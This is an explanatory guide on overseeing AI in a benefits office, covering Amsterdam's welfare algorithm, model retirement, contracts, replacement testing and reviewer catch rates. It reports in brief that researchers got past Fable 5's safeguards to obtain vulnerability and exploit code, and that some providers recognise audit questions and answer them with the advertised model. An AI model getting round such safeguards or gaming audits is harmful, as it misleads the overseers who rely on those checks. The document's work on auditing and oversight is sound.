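*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analyses code and aggregate results that the city provided. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that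 the city also projected savings of €2.4 million a year. The team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the algorithm's bias.

That condition depends on how one measures bias. The city chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the product of two others:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

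Measures of bias can disagree, so a manager who chooses one after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the system passes. The original model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.33% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.68% of the group. It flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants, and 39.60% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged about 13.7%. By the city's measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so by another common measure the model was biased against them.

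Amsterdam first tested the model on past applications, without consequences for the applicants, and tested its caseworkers too. The caseworkers wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's tendency. The team then changed the weight of different groups in the training data, and most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared.

The bias returned in live use. In the 2023 pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased, but the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024 and mentions growing political pressure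 as well as the results.

Part of the failure came from the design. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the score for a flag too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain the new bias. The model also completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

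Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw Smart Check as a way to make the benefits system more efficient and less biased, and valued an approach that would "see if it was going to work". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought its problems were fundamental and no technical change could fix them. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to drop the experiment. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports found that participants and experts still disagreed after the project ended over whether careful design can make such systems fair or whether some uses are incompatible with human rights.

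The pilot showed that the answer to de Koning's question was no. The council's members objected to the purpose, so the pilot could not have settled their objection even if the model had been accurate. An organisation has to settle that kind of objection when it chooses the purpose, before it runs a pilot.

For its own pilot, the benefits office might decide to stop if more than 3% of proposals are wrong, if the model wrongly proposes refusal for one group a quarter more often than for another, or if reviews take so long that the model saves no time. It should pick the 30 daily manual cases at random and have caseworkers decide them without seeing a proposal. Over 60 working days, that provides 1,800 cases for comparison, which Amsterdam lacked. With strict criteria, the office may end a project that one repair would have saved, so it should state in advance whether it allows a repair and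 a second test.

### The documents that show the work

Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, is a useful model for some of the paperwork. It records the system's purpose, data, impact assessments and human review process, in which one employee checks the flag, another investigates, and a third makes the final decision. It also lists the system as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes among the model's advantages that it judges applications better than staff do, which the pilot did not support. It dates the pilot to April to July 2023, whereas Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

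A complete set for the benefits office would therefore contain results as well as plans, each with a date and the name of the person who approved it:

| Document | What it should contain | Evidence that it is more than a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Permitted and excluded uses, and objections with the office's replies | A use that the office refused |
| Register of actions | Impact, reversibility and approval rule for each action | A revision when the software changed |
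| List of permissions | What the model can read, change and send | A test in which staff tried forbidden actions and the software blocked them |
| Referral rules | Conditions that send a case to a person, and the expected number a day | Actual referrals compared with that number |
| Fallback plan | Priority order, reserve staff and partial stops | A rehearsal with the number of cases completed |
| Pilot plan | Measures, comparison group and results that would end the project | A date before the pilot, and the decision that followed it |

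An auditor with little time should ask for the rehearsal record first, because it is the only document the office can't write without running a test. The office has to turn the model off for a day to find out how many applications its caseworkers can complete by hand.

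## Keeping control of a model that another company runs

The benefits office can pick a convenient day for its rehearsal, but the company that runs the model can also turn it off or replace it at a time the office didn't choose. How well the office copes then depends mostly on how it gets the model and what it arranged beforehand.

### Three ways to get a model

An organisation can call a model over an *API* (application programming interface), which lets its software send requests to the provider's servers and receive replies. It can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own servers. Or it can use an AI feature that a software company has put into a product, such as a "summarise" button in case management software.

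| | Model called over an API | Open-weight model on own servers | AI feature in bought software |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the logs | The office logs what it sends and receives; the provider keeps any other records | The office | The seller; the office sees what the product shows or exports |
| Fix the version | The office, until the provider retires that version | The office, for as long as it keeps the files and hardware | The seller, or the company that supplies the seller's model |
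| Change behaviour | The office through instructions and settings; the provider through weights and safety filters | The office, which can even retrain the weights | The seller; the office has only the settings on offer |
| Stop it | Either | The office | Either, but without a separate switch the office must stop the whole product |
| Delete data | Each deletes its own copies | The office | The seller and its suppliers, at the office's request |

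Running an open-weight model itself gives the office the most control but also the most work. The office needs suitable hardware and staff who can keep the model running, and it has no provider to call when something breaks. An office with 15 caseworkers will rarely have such staff. It could pay a hosting company to run the model, but then the host decides which copy answers each request, and the office has roughly the same control as any other API customer.

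The office has the least control over a model that is a feature in bought software, because the supplier can change the model without anyone in the office deciding on it. In ChatGPT, for example, organisations can build "custom GPTs", which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. When OpenAI retired several models from ChatGPT in early 2026, it automatically moved the custom GPTs that used them to the closest newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Administrators can turn some older models back on, but only for a transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. After that, staff are using their old instructions with a model that nobody has tested them on.

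The benefits office calls its model over an API, so it can specify which version to use, keep its own log, rewrite the model's instructions and stop sending it applications. But the provider decides when to retire that version, what the safety filters block and when to delete its own copies of the data.

### The contract terms that carry control

The office needs a written promise for each thing the provider controls. It can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes as non-binding templates for public bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* lists a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary on how to adapt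 them. The Commission calls the high-risk version a working document that does not reflect its official position, and says that whoever uses it bears full responsibility.

According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the clauses largely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and private companies are starting to treat them as a standard too. Following the Act limits how useful the clauses are to an office that buys access to a hosted model. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow human oversight, but it sets no notice period for retiring a model, so the office has to write one itself.

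*No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* argues more broadly that buyers who hope for "plug and play" guidance will be disappointed, because the annexes still need a library of well-developed options. The criticism is fair, because a clause that promises "appropriate notice" gives the benefits office very little until somebody fills in the number of months, and a small office may not know what number to ask for.

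The American counterpart is memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), in which the director of the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies how to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at reasonable cost. It covers a purchase from market research to the close of the contract. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* mentions specific directives on performance monitoring and vendor lock-in, and AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* names lock-in as a main concern. Lock-in is a dependence on one supplier that makes leaving too costly. It weakens every other term of the contract, because a provider has little reason to keep a promise to a customer who cannot leave.

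A federal agency spends enough to press for these terms, but a benefits office with 15 caseworkers will mostly get the provider's standard terms. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises API customers at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers can pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

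OpenAI gives these notice periods in its documentation, which it can edit. A buyer should therefore copy the notice period into the contract, or have the contract refer to the version of the documentation in place on the day it is signed.

| Term | What the office should ask for | What a small buyer can probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Notice before any change to weights, safety filters or default settings | Notice of retirements, but not of every change to a filter |
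| Pinned version | The right to call one dated version | Yes, over an API that offers dated versions |
| Retirement date | A fixed date, or 12 months' notice | About six months, with an exception for safety and compliance |
| Access to logs | The provider's record of the version and filters behind each reply | Its own log, and any version name that comes with the reply |
| Incident notice | Word within two days of a fault that affects outputs | Notice of personal data breaches; general announcements for other faults |
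| Audit | The right to test the system and question the provider | Outside auditors' reports, and permission to run its own tests |
| Deletion | Deletion after a set period, with written confirmation | Deletion or return of personal data when the service ends |
| Help with leaving | Export of data in a usable format, and access during the move | Export of its own data, with little staff time |

An EU buyer of any size has more legal protection over the deletion of its data than over the retirement of a model. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the office's contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf must require the company to delete or return the data when the service ends. The contract must also allow audits of how the company handles the data. No comparable rule makes a provider keep an old model running. The office should therefore use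 its limited bargaining power to negotiate notice periods and access during a move, which also matter when it withdraws the system.

Many small buyers deal with a software seller that rents its model from a large provider. The seller will often accept terms that the provider would refuse, but it cannot keep a promise that the provider does not support. If the seller promises a fixed version for two years and the provider retires it early with six months' notice, the buyer can claim for breach of contract but no longer has the model. The buyer should ask which model the product uses and what the seller's contract with the provider says about retirement.

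A large reseller can sometimes promise customers more time with a model than the provider's minimum notice period. *The Codex Model Sunset* (2026), a blog post, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex became the default model in the business editions of GitHub's coding assistant in May 2026, with support committed until 4 February 2027. OpenAI promises only three months' notice for such variants.

### Scheduled retirement

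Providers eventually shut down even pinned versions. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told API customers that on 11 December it would shut down the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5, which would then be 16 months old. The benefits office should therefore plan to replace its model every year or two. Some versions are shut down much sooner. When OpenAI shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest` in February 2026, it recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` as the replacement, then shut that down five months later.

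The retirement date also depends on how a customer accesses the model. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that subscribers lose GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on 14 October 2026, while developers can continue to call it over the API. As of August 2026, OpenAI's list of API retirements gave no shutdown date for GPT-5.5. An office whose caseworkers use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT therefore has to switch models by 14 October, while one whose software calls the API can keep it for now.

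Subscribers also tend to get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave most users 15 days. Later that year it allowed 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. Fifteen days would hardly be enough for the benefits office to test a replacement, let alone find another if the first failed.

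To pin a version, the office has to use that version's exact name. Providers also offer *aliases*, which are names they can point at another model. For example, the alias `gpt-5.6` sends requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. If the office's software uses an alias, the provider can change the model without any change to the office's code.

If the office requests a model by its exact name, it gets an error after the shutdown date. Private DevOps, a technical website, describes the same abrupt failure for GPT-5's retirement in December. An error is better for the manager than an automatic switch to an untested model, provided somebody has the date in a calendar. The website adds that Microsoft's Azure, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, has a separate retirement schedule, so the office needs the date from the company it pays. It should also get the date confirmed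 in writing, because OpenAI's list gives both 26 March and 23 October 2026 as shutdown dates for one old model, `gpt-4-1106-preview`.

The model's name may be in more places than the manager expects. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex for subscribers, its *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of the release notes, told them to check workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. A scheduled task that nobody updated could fail overnight while the main software works normally.

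Providers retire tools as well as models. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI will close both its store of reusable prompts and Evals, the platform where customers test models. Existing tests become read-only on 31 October. A customer that used GPT-5 and kept its tests on Evals would lose the ability to edit them six weeks before it had to replace the model. The benefits office should keep its instructions, test cases and results on its own systems, where it can use them with any provider's model.

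### Testing a replacement on 500 cases

Suppose that the provider announces the retirement of the office's model and recommends a successor. The office runs both models on the same 500 archived applications, with the same instructions, and compares every proposal with the right answer. The old model gets 10 wrong and the new one 25. They share three of those errors, so the new model makes 22 new errors and cures seven old ones:

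| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 468 | 22 | 490 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 475 | 25 | 500 |

Some of this difference could be luck, since another 500 applications would give different numbers. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of results on the same cases, measures how easily luck alone could produce a difference this large. The test uses only the 29 applications that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the remaining 471 give no reason to prefer either model.

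If the two models were equally accurate, each of those 29 applications would be like a coin toss, as likely to count against the old model as against the new one. The office would expect a split of about 15 to 14. McNemar's formula squares the difference between the two counts and divides it by their sum:

(22 − 7)² / (22 + 7) = 225 / 29 ≈ 7.76

If the two models were equally accurate, the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would be 7.76 or more about 0.5% of the time. The formula is an approximation, and with only 29 applications it is safer to calculate the coin-toss odds directly. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 7, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, so the new model is very probably worse at this work.

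The error rate rises from 2% to 5%, which would mean 100 wrong proposals a day instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, or 18 to 102 more wrong proposals a day. At a 5% error rate, each caseworker would get six or seven wrong proposals a day instead of two or three, and would still have three minutes for each review.

The office should not switch to this model as it stands. An error rate of 5% would also have failed the pilot, where the limit was 3%. But the office wrote its instructions for the old model, and the new one may need different instructions. Staff can read the 22 new errors, look for a pattern and rewrite the instructions. They then need 500 different applications for the second test, because instructions adjusted to the first 500 will work better on those than on new ones. In the meantime, the office should test at least one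 other model.

If no model passes before the shutdown date, the office could use the new model for only some of the work. For example, if most of the 22 errors concern self-employed applicants, the office could handle those 200 applications a day by hand and use the model for the rest, but it would need the same four additional caseworkers as in a partial stop. If the errors have no pattern, the office has to use the fallback or accept a worse model, and the manager should record who made that choice.

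The result is less reliable if the archived answers are wrong. If caseworkers saw the old model's proposals before deciding the archived cases, they will have accepted some of its mistakes, which the archive now records as right answers. The test then counts the old model as right for repeating those mistakes and the new model as wrong for avoiding them. The 30 applications a day that caseworkers decide without a proposal do not have this problem, and they add up to 500 in 17 working days. People make mistakes on those too, so a second caseworker should decide the 32 applications that at least one model got wrong. At 12 minutes each, this takes less than one working day.

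McNemar's test also counts every error equally, whether the model proposes refusing a valid claim or paying five euros too much, so the manager has to look at the errors themselves before deciding. A new model that makes as many errors as the old one could still be unacceptable if more of them are wrongful refusals.

One model may be worse than another even if the difference in their test results could be due to chance. If the new model had made 12 new errors and corrected seven old ones, two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven 36% of the time. But the result would also be compatible with as many as 54 additional wrong proposals a day. The office should decide before the test how large an increase it can tolerate, and use more than 500 applications if it needs to rule out a small increase.

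### Suspension without notice

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that Anthropic would disable both models for every customer and keep its other models available.

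The cause was a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this ability was not unusual, because several less capable models could do the same in its own tests. It still trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after about 18 days. *Fable’s return and fallout* reports that customers who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft regained access a little later.

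A European benefits office would have lost the model even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because the order covered foreigners outside the United States. The order arrived at nearly 11:30 p.m. Brussels time, so staff would probably have found out on Monday morning. They would then have worked 12 days without the model, making 525 decisions a day by hand, and the backlog would have reached 17,700 applications. The office could review 100 additional applications a day afterwards, so clearing the backlog would have taken about eight months.

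Few contract terms would have helped. A six-month notice period with a compliance exception does not cover a government order, and a provider is unlikely to promise to disobey one. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce, so a buyer should allow for another standoff.

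Anthropic's other models kept working, so if the office had already tested one of them, it could have switched on Monday with a test result to justify the choice. A backup model from the same provider is the cheapest protection because it needs no second contract. It fails if an order, a technical failure or a bankruptcy affects the whole provider. A model from another company protects against that too, but the office then needs a second agreement on personal data and has to repeat its tests whenever either model changes. An office that pays for people's rent and food can justify the extra cost more easily than one that uses a model to draft newsletters.

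Fable 5 also kept its name but behaved differently after its return. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding, notify the user, and send the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and its refactoring score from 73.6 to 38.4. The group attributed the drops to requests that the classifier had diverted to the older model. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody has independently verified these results.

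The classifier targets cybersecurity, so it might never have affected a benefits application. The office could only find out by rerunning its 500 cases, and it should do so whenever a suspended model returns. A contract that promises notice of a "new model version" might not cover this kind of change, because Anthropic changed the safeguards and kept the name. The notice clause should also mention changes to filters.

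### Changes that nobody announces

Anthropic announced its new classifier, but a provider can also change what it serves without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines *model substitution*, in which a provider secretly uses a different model from the one it advertises and bills for, usually to save money. The substitute may be a smaller model or a *quantized* copy, which is cheaper to run because it stores the weights as less precise numbers.

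A customer who sees only the replies will find this hard to prove. The paper describes providers that recognise test questions and answer them with the real model, or that randomly mix replies from both models. A quantized copy is also hard to detect because it comes from the same model and may give mostly the same answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a company hosting an open-weight model is actually serving that model. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model and ranks each reply from the API among the copy's replies to the same question. If the host serves the same model, the ranks should spread evenly, so a cluster suggests a different model. The researchers tested how well several methods could detect a 4-bit quantized copy of Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open-weight model, as that copy answered a growing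 share of requests. On five real services, their method's results closely matched those of other methods.

An honest host can fail such a check if it has changed how randomly the model picks words or added hidden standing instructions, because either will alter the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to distinguish these changes from partial substitution, in which the host answers only some requests with a different model. An honest change in settings shifts nearly all replies a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most of them alone and adds a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write, which the method looks for. In the company's own tests, it produced few false alarms across a range of honest providers, detected substitution with a small number of requests even when only a small share of replies was substituted,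 and did better than adapted versions of earlier methods.

These methods suit a customer who rents an open-weight model, because someone can download the same model and use it for comparison. The benefits office has no copy of its provider's model, but it can compare the model's current proposals with its earlier ones. Each week the office could send the same 100 archived applications through the API and count how many proposals differ from those the pinned version made at the start.

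Some proposals will differ even if nothing has changed, because language models choose words partly at random. Suppose trial runs show this happens in 1% of cases. If the office investigates whenever four or more of the 100 proposals differ, it will have about one false alarm a year. In the 500-case test, only one of the two models was right on 29 cases, so a complete switch to the new model would change at least 5.8% of proposals. The weekly check would catch that switch in the first week about five times out of six. The check takes no caseworker time until there is an alarm, and it adds 1% to the number of requests.

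The check would almost certainly miss a substitute that answered one request in ten, because the substitute would change fewer than one additional proposal in 100. It would also miss a change that affects the summaries but not the proposals, so a caseworker should compare a few summaries each time. Routine monitoring of the error rate may catch what this check misses, though identifying the cause that way takes longer.

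After an alarm, the office should rerun all 500 cases and ask the provider what it changed. The provider may have changed a setting for good reasons, and the new results may even be better. If they are worse, the office can treat the changed model as a replacement that failed its test and move to the second model while the provider investigates.

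## Choosing reviewers and giving them a real chance to catch errors

Even a model that has passed its 500-case test makes mistakes, and the caseworkers are the last people who can catch them before a letter goes out. If they catch 60% of the 40 wrong proposals a day, the other 16 become wrong decisions, or 80 in a working week. The AI Act requires the office to assign competent overseers but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

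### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight, each a matter of degree. *Causal power* means the reviewer can change the outcome. *Epistemic access* means she knows enough about the case and the system to recognise a risk and act on it. *Self-control* means she can stay attentive, decide freely and carry out her decision. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to prevent harm and has no conflicting interest.

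In the benefits office, a reviewer has causal power if pressing the reject button changes the decision without anyone else's consent. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer by default.

For epistemic access, the caseworker needs the application and its attachments on her screen, because a summary that leaves out a second income looks as complete as one that includes it. She also needs to see what her approval will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and links 31 of them to approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. An "accept" button has the same fault if the screen does not show the amount of the award.

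The office should choose caseworkers who could decide the application without the model, and then train them on the model's known mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that such training helps people find errors later. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes a similar practice at airlines, where pilots learn how automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills. The office's 30 random manual cases a day likewise help caseworkers keep their skills.

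The staffing plan does not give the 15 caseworkers enough time to deal with the errors they catch. Rejecting a proposal and deciding the case by hand takes nine minutes longer than accepting it, so catching 24 errors a day adds 216 minutes of work. The office has only 300 spare minutes a day, and the random manual cases already take 270 of them. This makes accepting a doubtful proposal the easiest choice.

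The office needs a sixteenth caseworker. It should also count each rejection as 12 minutes of work, or the most careful caseworkers will appear to be the slowest. Paperwork can discourage rejections too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through if they doubt they can justify rejecting it.

### Experiments with reviewers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether reviewers stop a system from discriminating. The study, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" system that ignored gender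 and nationality or a generic one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both systems equally. Without advice, they had slightly favoured women. The fair system's advice removed that preference, while the generic system's advice led them to discriminate against women and Italians, despite the warning and their freedom to disagree.

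The participants also often rejected the system's advice. Even when it clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. A benefits office should therefore write down which reasons justify overriding the system, because a caseworker's general impression of an applicant may be the kind of bias that the rules exist to exclude.

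Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much more deference. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give confident wrong answers to some of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*.

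In Shaw and Nave's later experiments, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall, but those who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). Giving reviewers more time per case may therefore achieve little on its own. Paying people for each right answer and giving them immediate feedback had a larger effect, raising the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, and because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, nobody can tell which one worked.

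The 79.8% figure comes from volunteers solving puzzles, so it is not an estimate of what trained caseworkers would do. The professionals in Italy and Germany had preferences about applicants before they saw any advice, whereas the puzzle solvers mainly had a reason to save effort. Benefit decisions involve both preferences and effort, so the office has to watch for caseworkers who reject proposals for bad reasons as well as those who accept them without reading them.

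### Attention over a long day

Coding agents ask programmers to approve individual commands, often dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to see whether they would catch a dangerous one. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

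A caseworker who spends three minutes on each proposal reaches her fiftieth after two and a half hours, with 83 still to come. The decline may be smaller for her than for Anthropic's testers, who worked on an artificial project where they had nothing of their own to lose. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that in their own work they too grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

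*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links reviewers' attention to having a stimulating task and some autonomy. The benefits office could spread each caseworker's two manual cases through the day instead of leaving them until the end, and let her choose when to switch between types of benefit.

### Why a better model makes review harder

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI support did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

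In one of those experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. With pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The experiments are now old, and today's models are much stronger, so there are probably more tasks where a reviewer lowers accuracy. The benefits office can see how this happens from its own numbers. Caseworkers see 1,960 correct proposals a day. If they wrongly reject 1% of them, they create about 20 wrong decisions. With the 16 errors they miss, that makes 36, hardly better than the 40 that would go out without review.

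If a new model halves the error rate and the caseworkers work as before, they catch 12 of the 20 wrong proposals but still wrongly reject about 20 right ones. Review then raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 28. The assumed 1% rate of wrongful rejection is not pessimistic, since people who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected 7.3% of its right answers.

Review could still be worthwhile if caseworkers mostly catch wrongful refusals and their own mistakes mostly do less harm. To find out, the office has to check the overrides as well as the approvals. Having a second caseworker decide all 44 overridden cases from scratch would take 528 minutes a day, more than one full-time job, so the office might start with a sample.

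### Override rates and planted errors

Suppose that caseworkers correctly reject 24 proposals a day, an override rate of 1.2%. The responsible manager cannot tell from this figure whether the model is good or the caseworkers are inattentive, because the number of justified overrides is the number of wrong proposals multiplied by the share that caseworkers catch. All of these offices would report the same 24:

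| Wrong proposals a day | Share caught | Justified overrides | Wrong proposals that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 24 | 0 |
| 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| 120 | 20% | 24 | 96 |

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users, so someone who approves everything in advance may still be watching.

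The manager can tell the two explanations apart by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Each day the office mixes ten archived applications into the live ones, with current dates and proposals it knows are wrong. The case software holds back the results so no letter goes out. The ten extra reviews take 30 minutes a day, which 16 caseworkers can manage.

After 20 working days the office has 200 results. If caseworkers caught 120 of the errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. Dividing the 24 justified overrides a day by 0.6 gives an estimate of 40 wrong proposals a day, or between 36 and 45 given the uncertainty in the catch rate. If caseworkers had caught only 40 of the 200 errors, the estimate would be 120 wrong proposals a day.

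If staff plant invented errors that are easier to spot than the model's own, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimate of wrong proposals too low. The comparison with the random manual cases is a better source of errors. It should turn up about 12 of the model's real errors a month, which the office can reuse with different caseworkers.

It should tell caseworkers that some errors are planted, but not which ones, and show them the right answer immediately after each planted error, which is the kind of feedback Shaw and Nave's participants received. It should not rank people on the results, because each caseworker sees only about 13 planted errors a month, and someone who catches eight of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 32% to 86%.

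### Ben Green's objection and the reply

Ben Green, a critic of oversight rules for government algorithms, doubts that an organisation should rely on reviewers at all. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found a lack of evidence that people can do the oversight these policies require. He argues that the rules can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person takes the blame when the system fails.

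The Straits Times column quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the benefits office, the caseworker's name is on the wrongful refusal, even though someone else bought the model and set the three-minute limit.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to judge whether the blame is fair. They hold that a person is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker with an incomplete summary and no time to open the attachments lacks epistemic access, so she is not responsible for missing what they contained. People seem to sense this when they have no real say. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than those with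 one. If an office gives its reviewers no real choice, they may likewise stop feeling that the decisions are theirs.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written while the Act was still a proposal, responds to the same weakness differently, arguing that the law should require tests of whether oversight works. It opens with the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Nobody could have responded in that time, and a realistic test might have shown this beforehand.

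The reply partly agrees with Green, who also wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. The Act as passed does not require deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, so his objection still applies to an office that does only what the Act requires. Planting errors to test reviewers answers the part of his objection about missing evidence, if a bad result has consequences. The benefits office could decide in advance that if the catch rate falls below 50%, it will send fewer cases to the model until the rate recovers.

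An office that has measured its reviewers catching 60% of about 200 wrong decisions a week knows that about 80 will still go out. The responsible manager has accepted those errors by keeping the system running, and should sign a written statement saying so.

### Comparing the remedies

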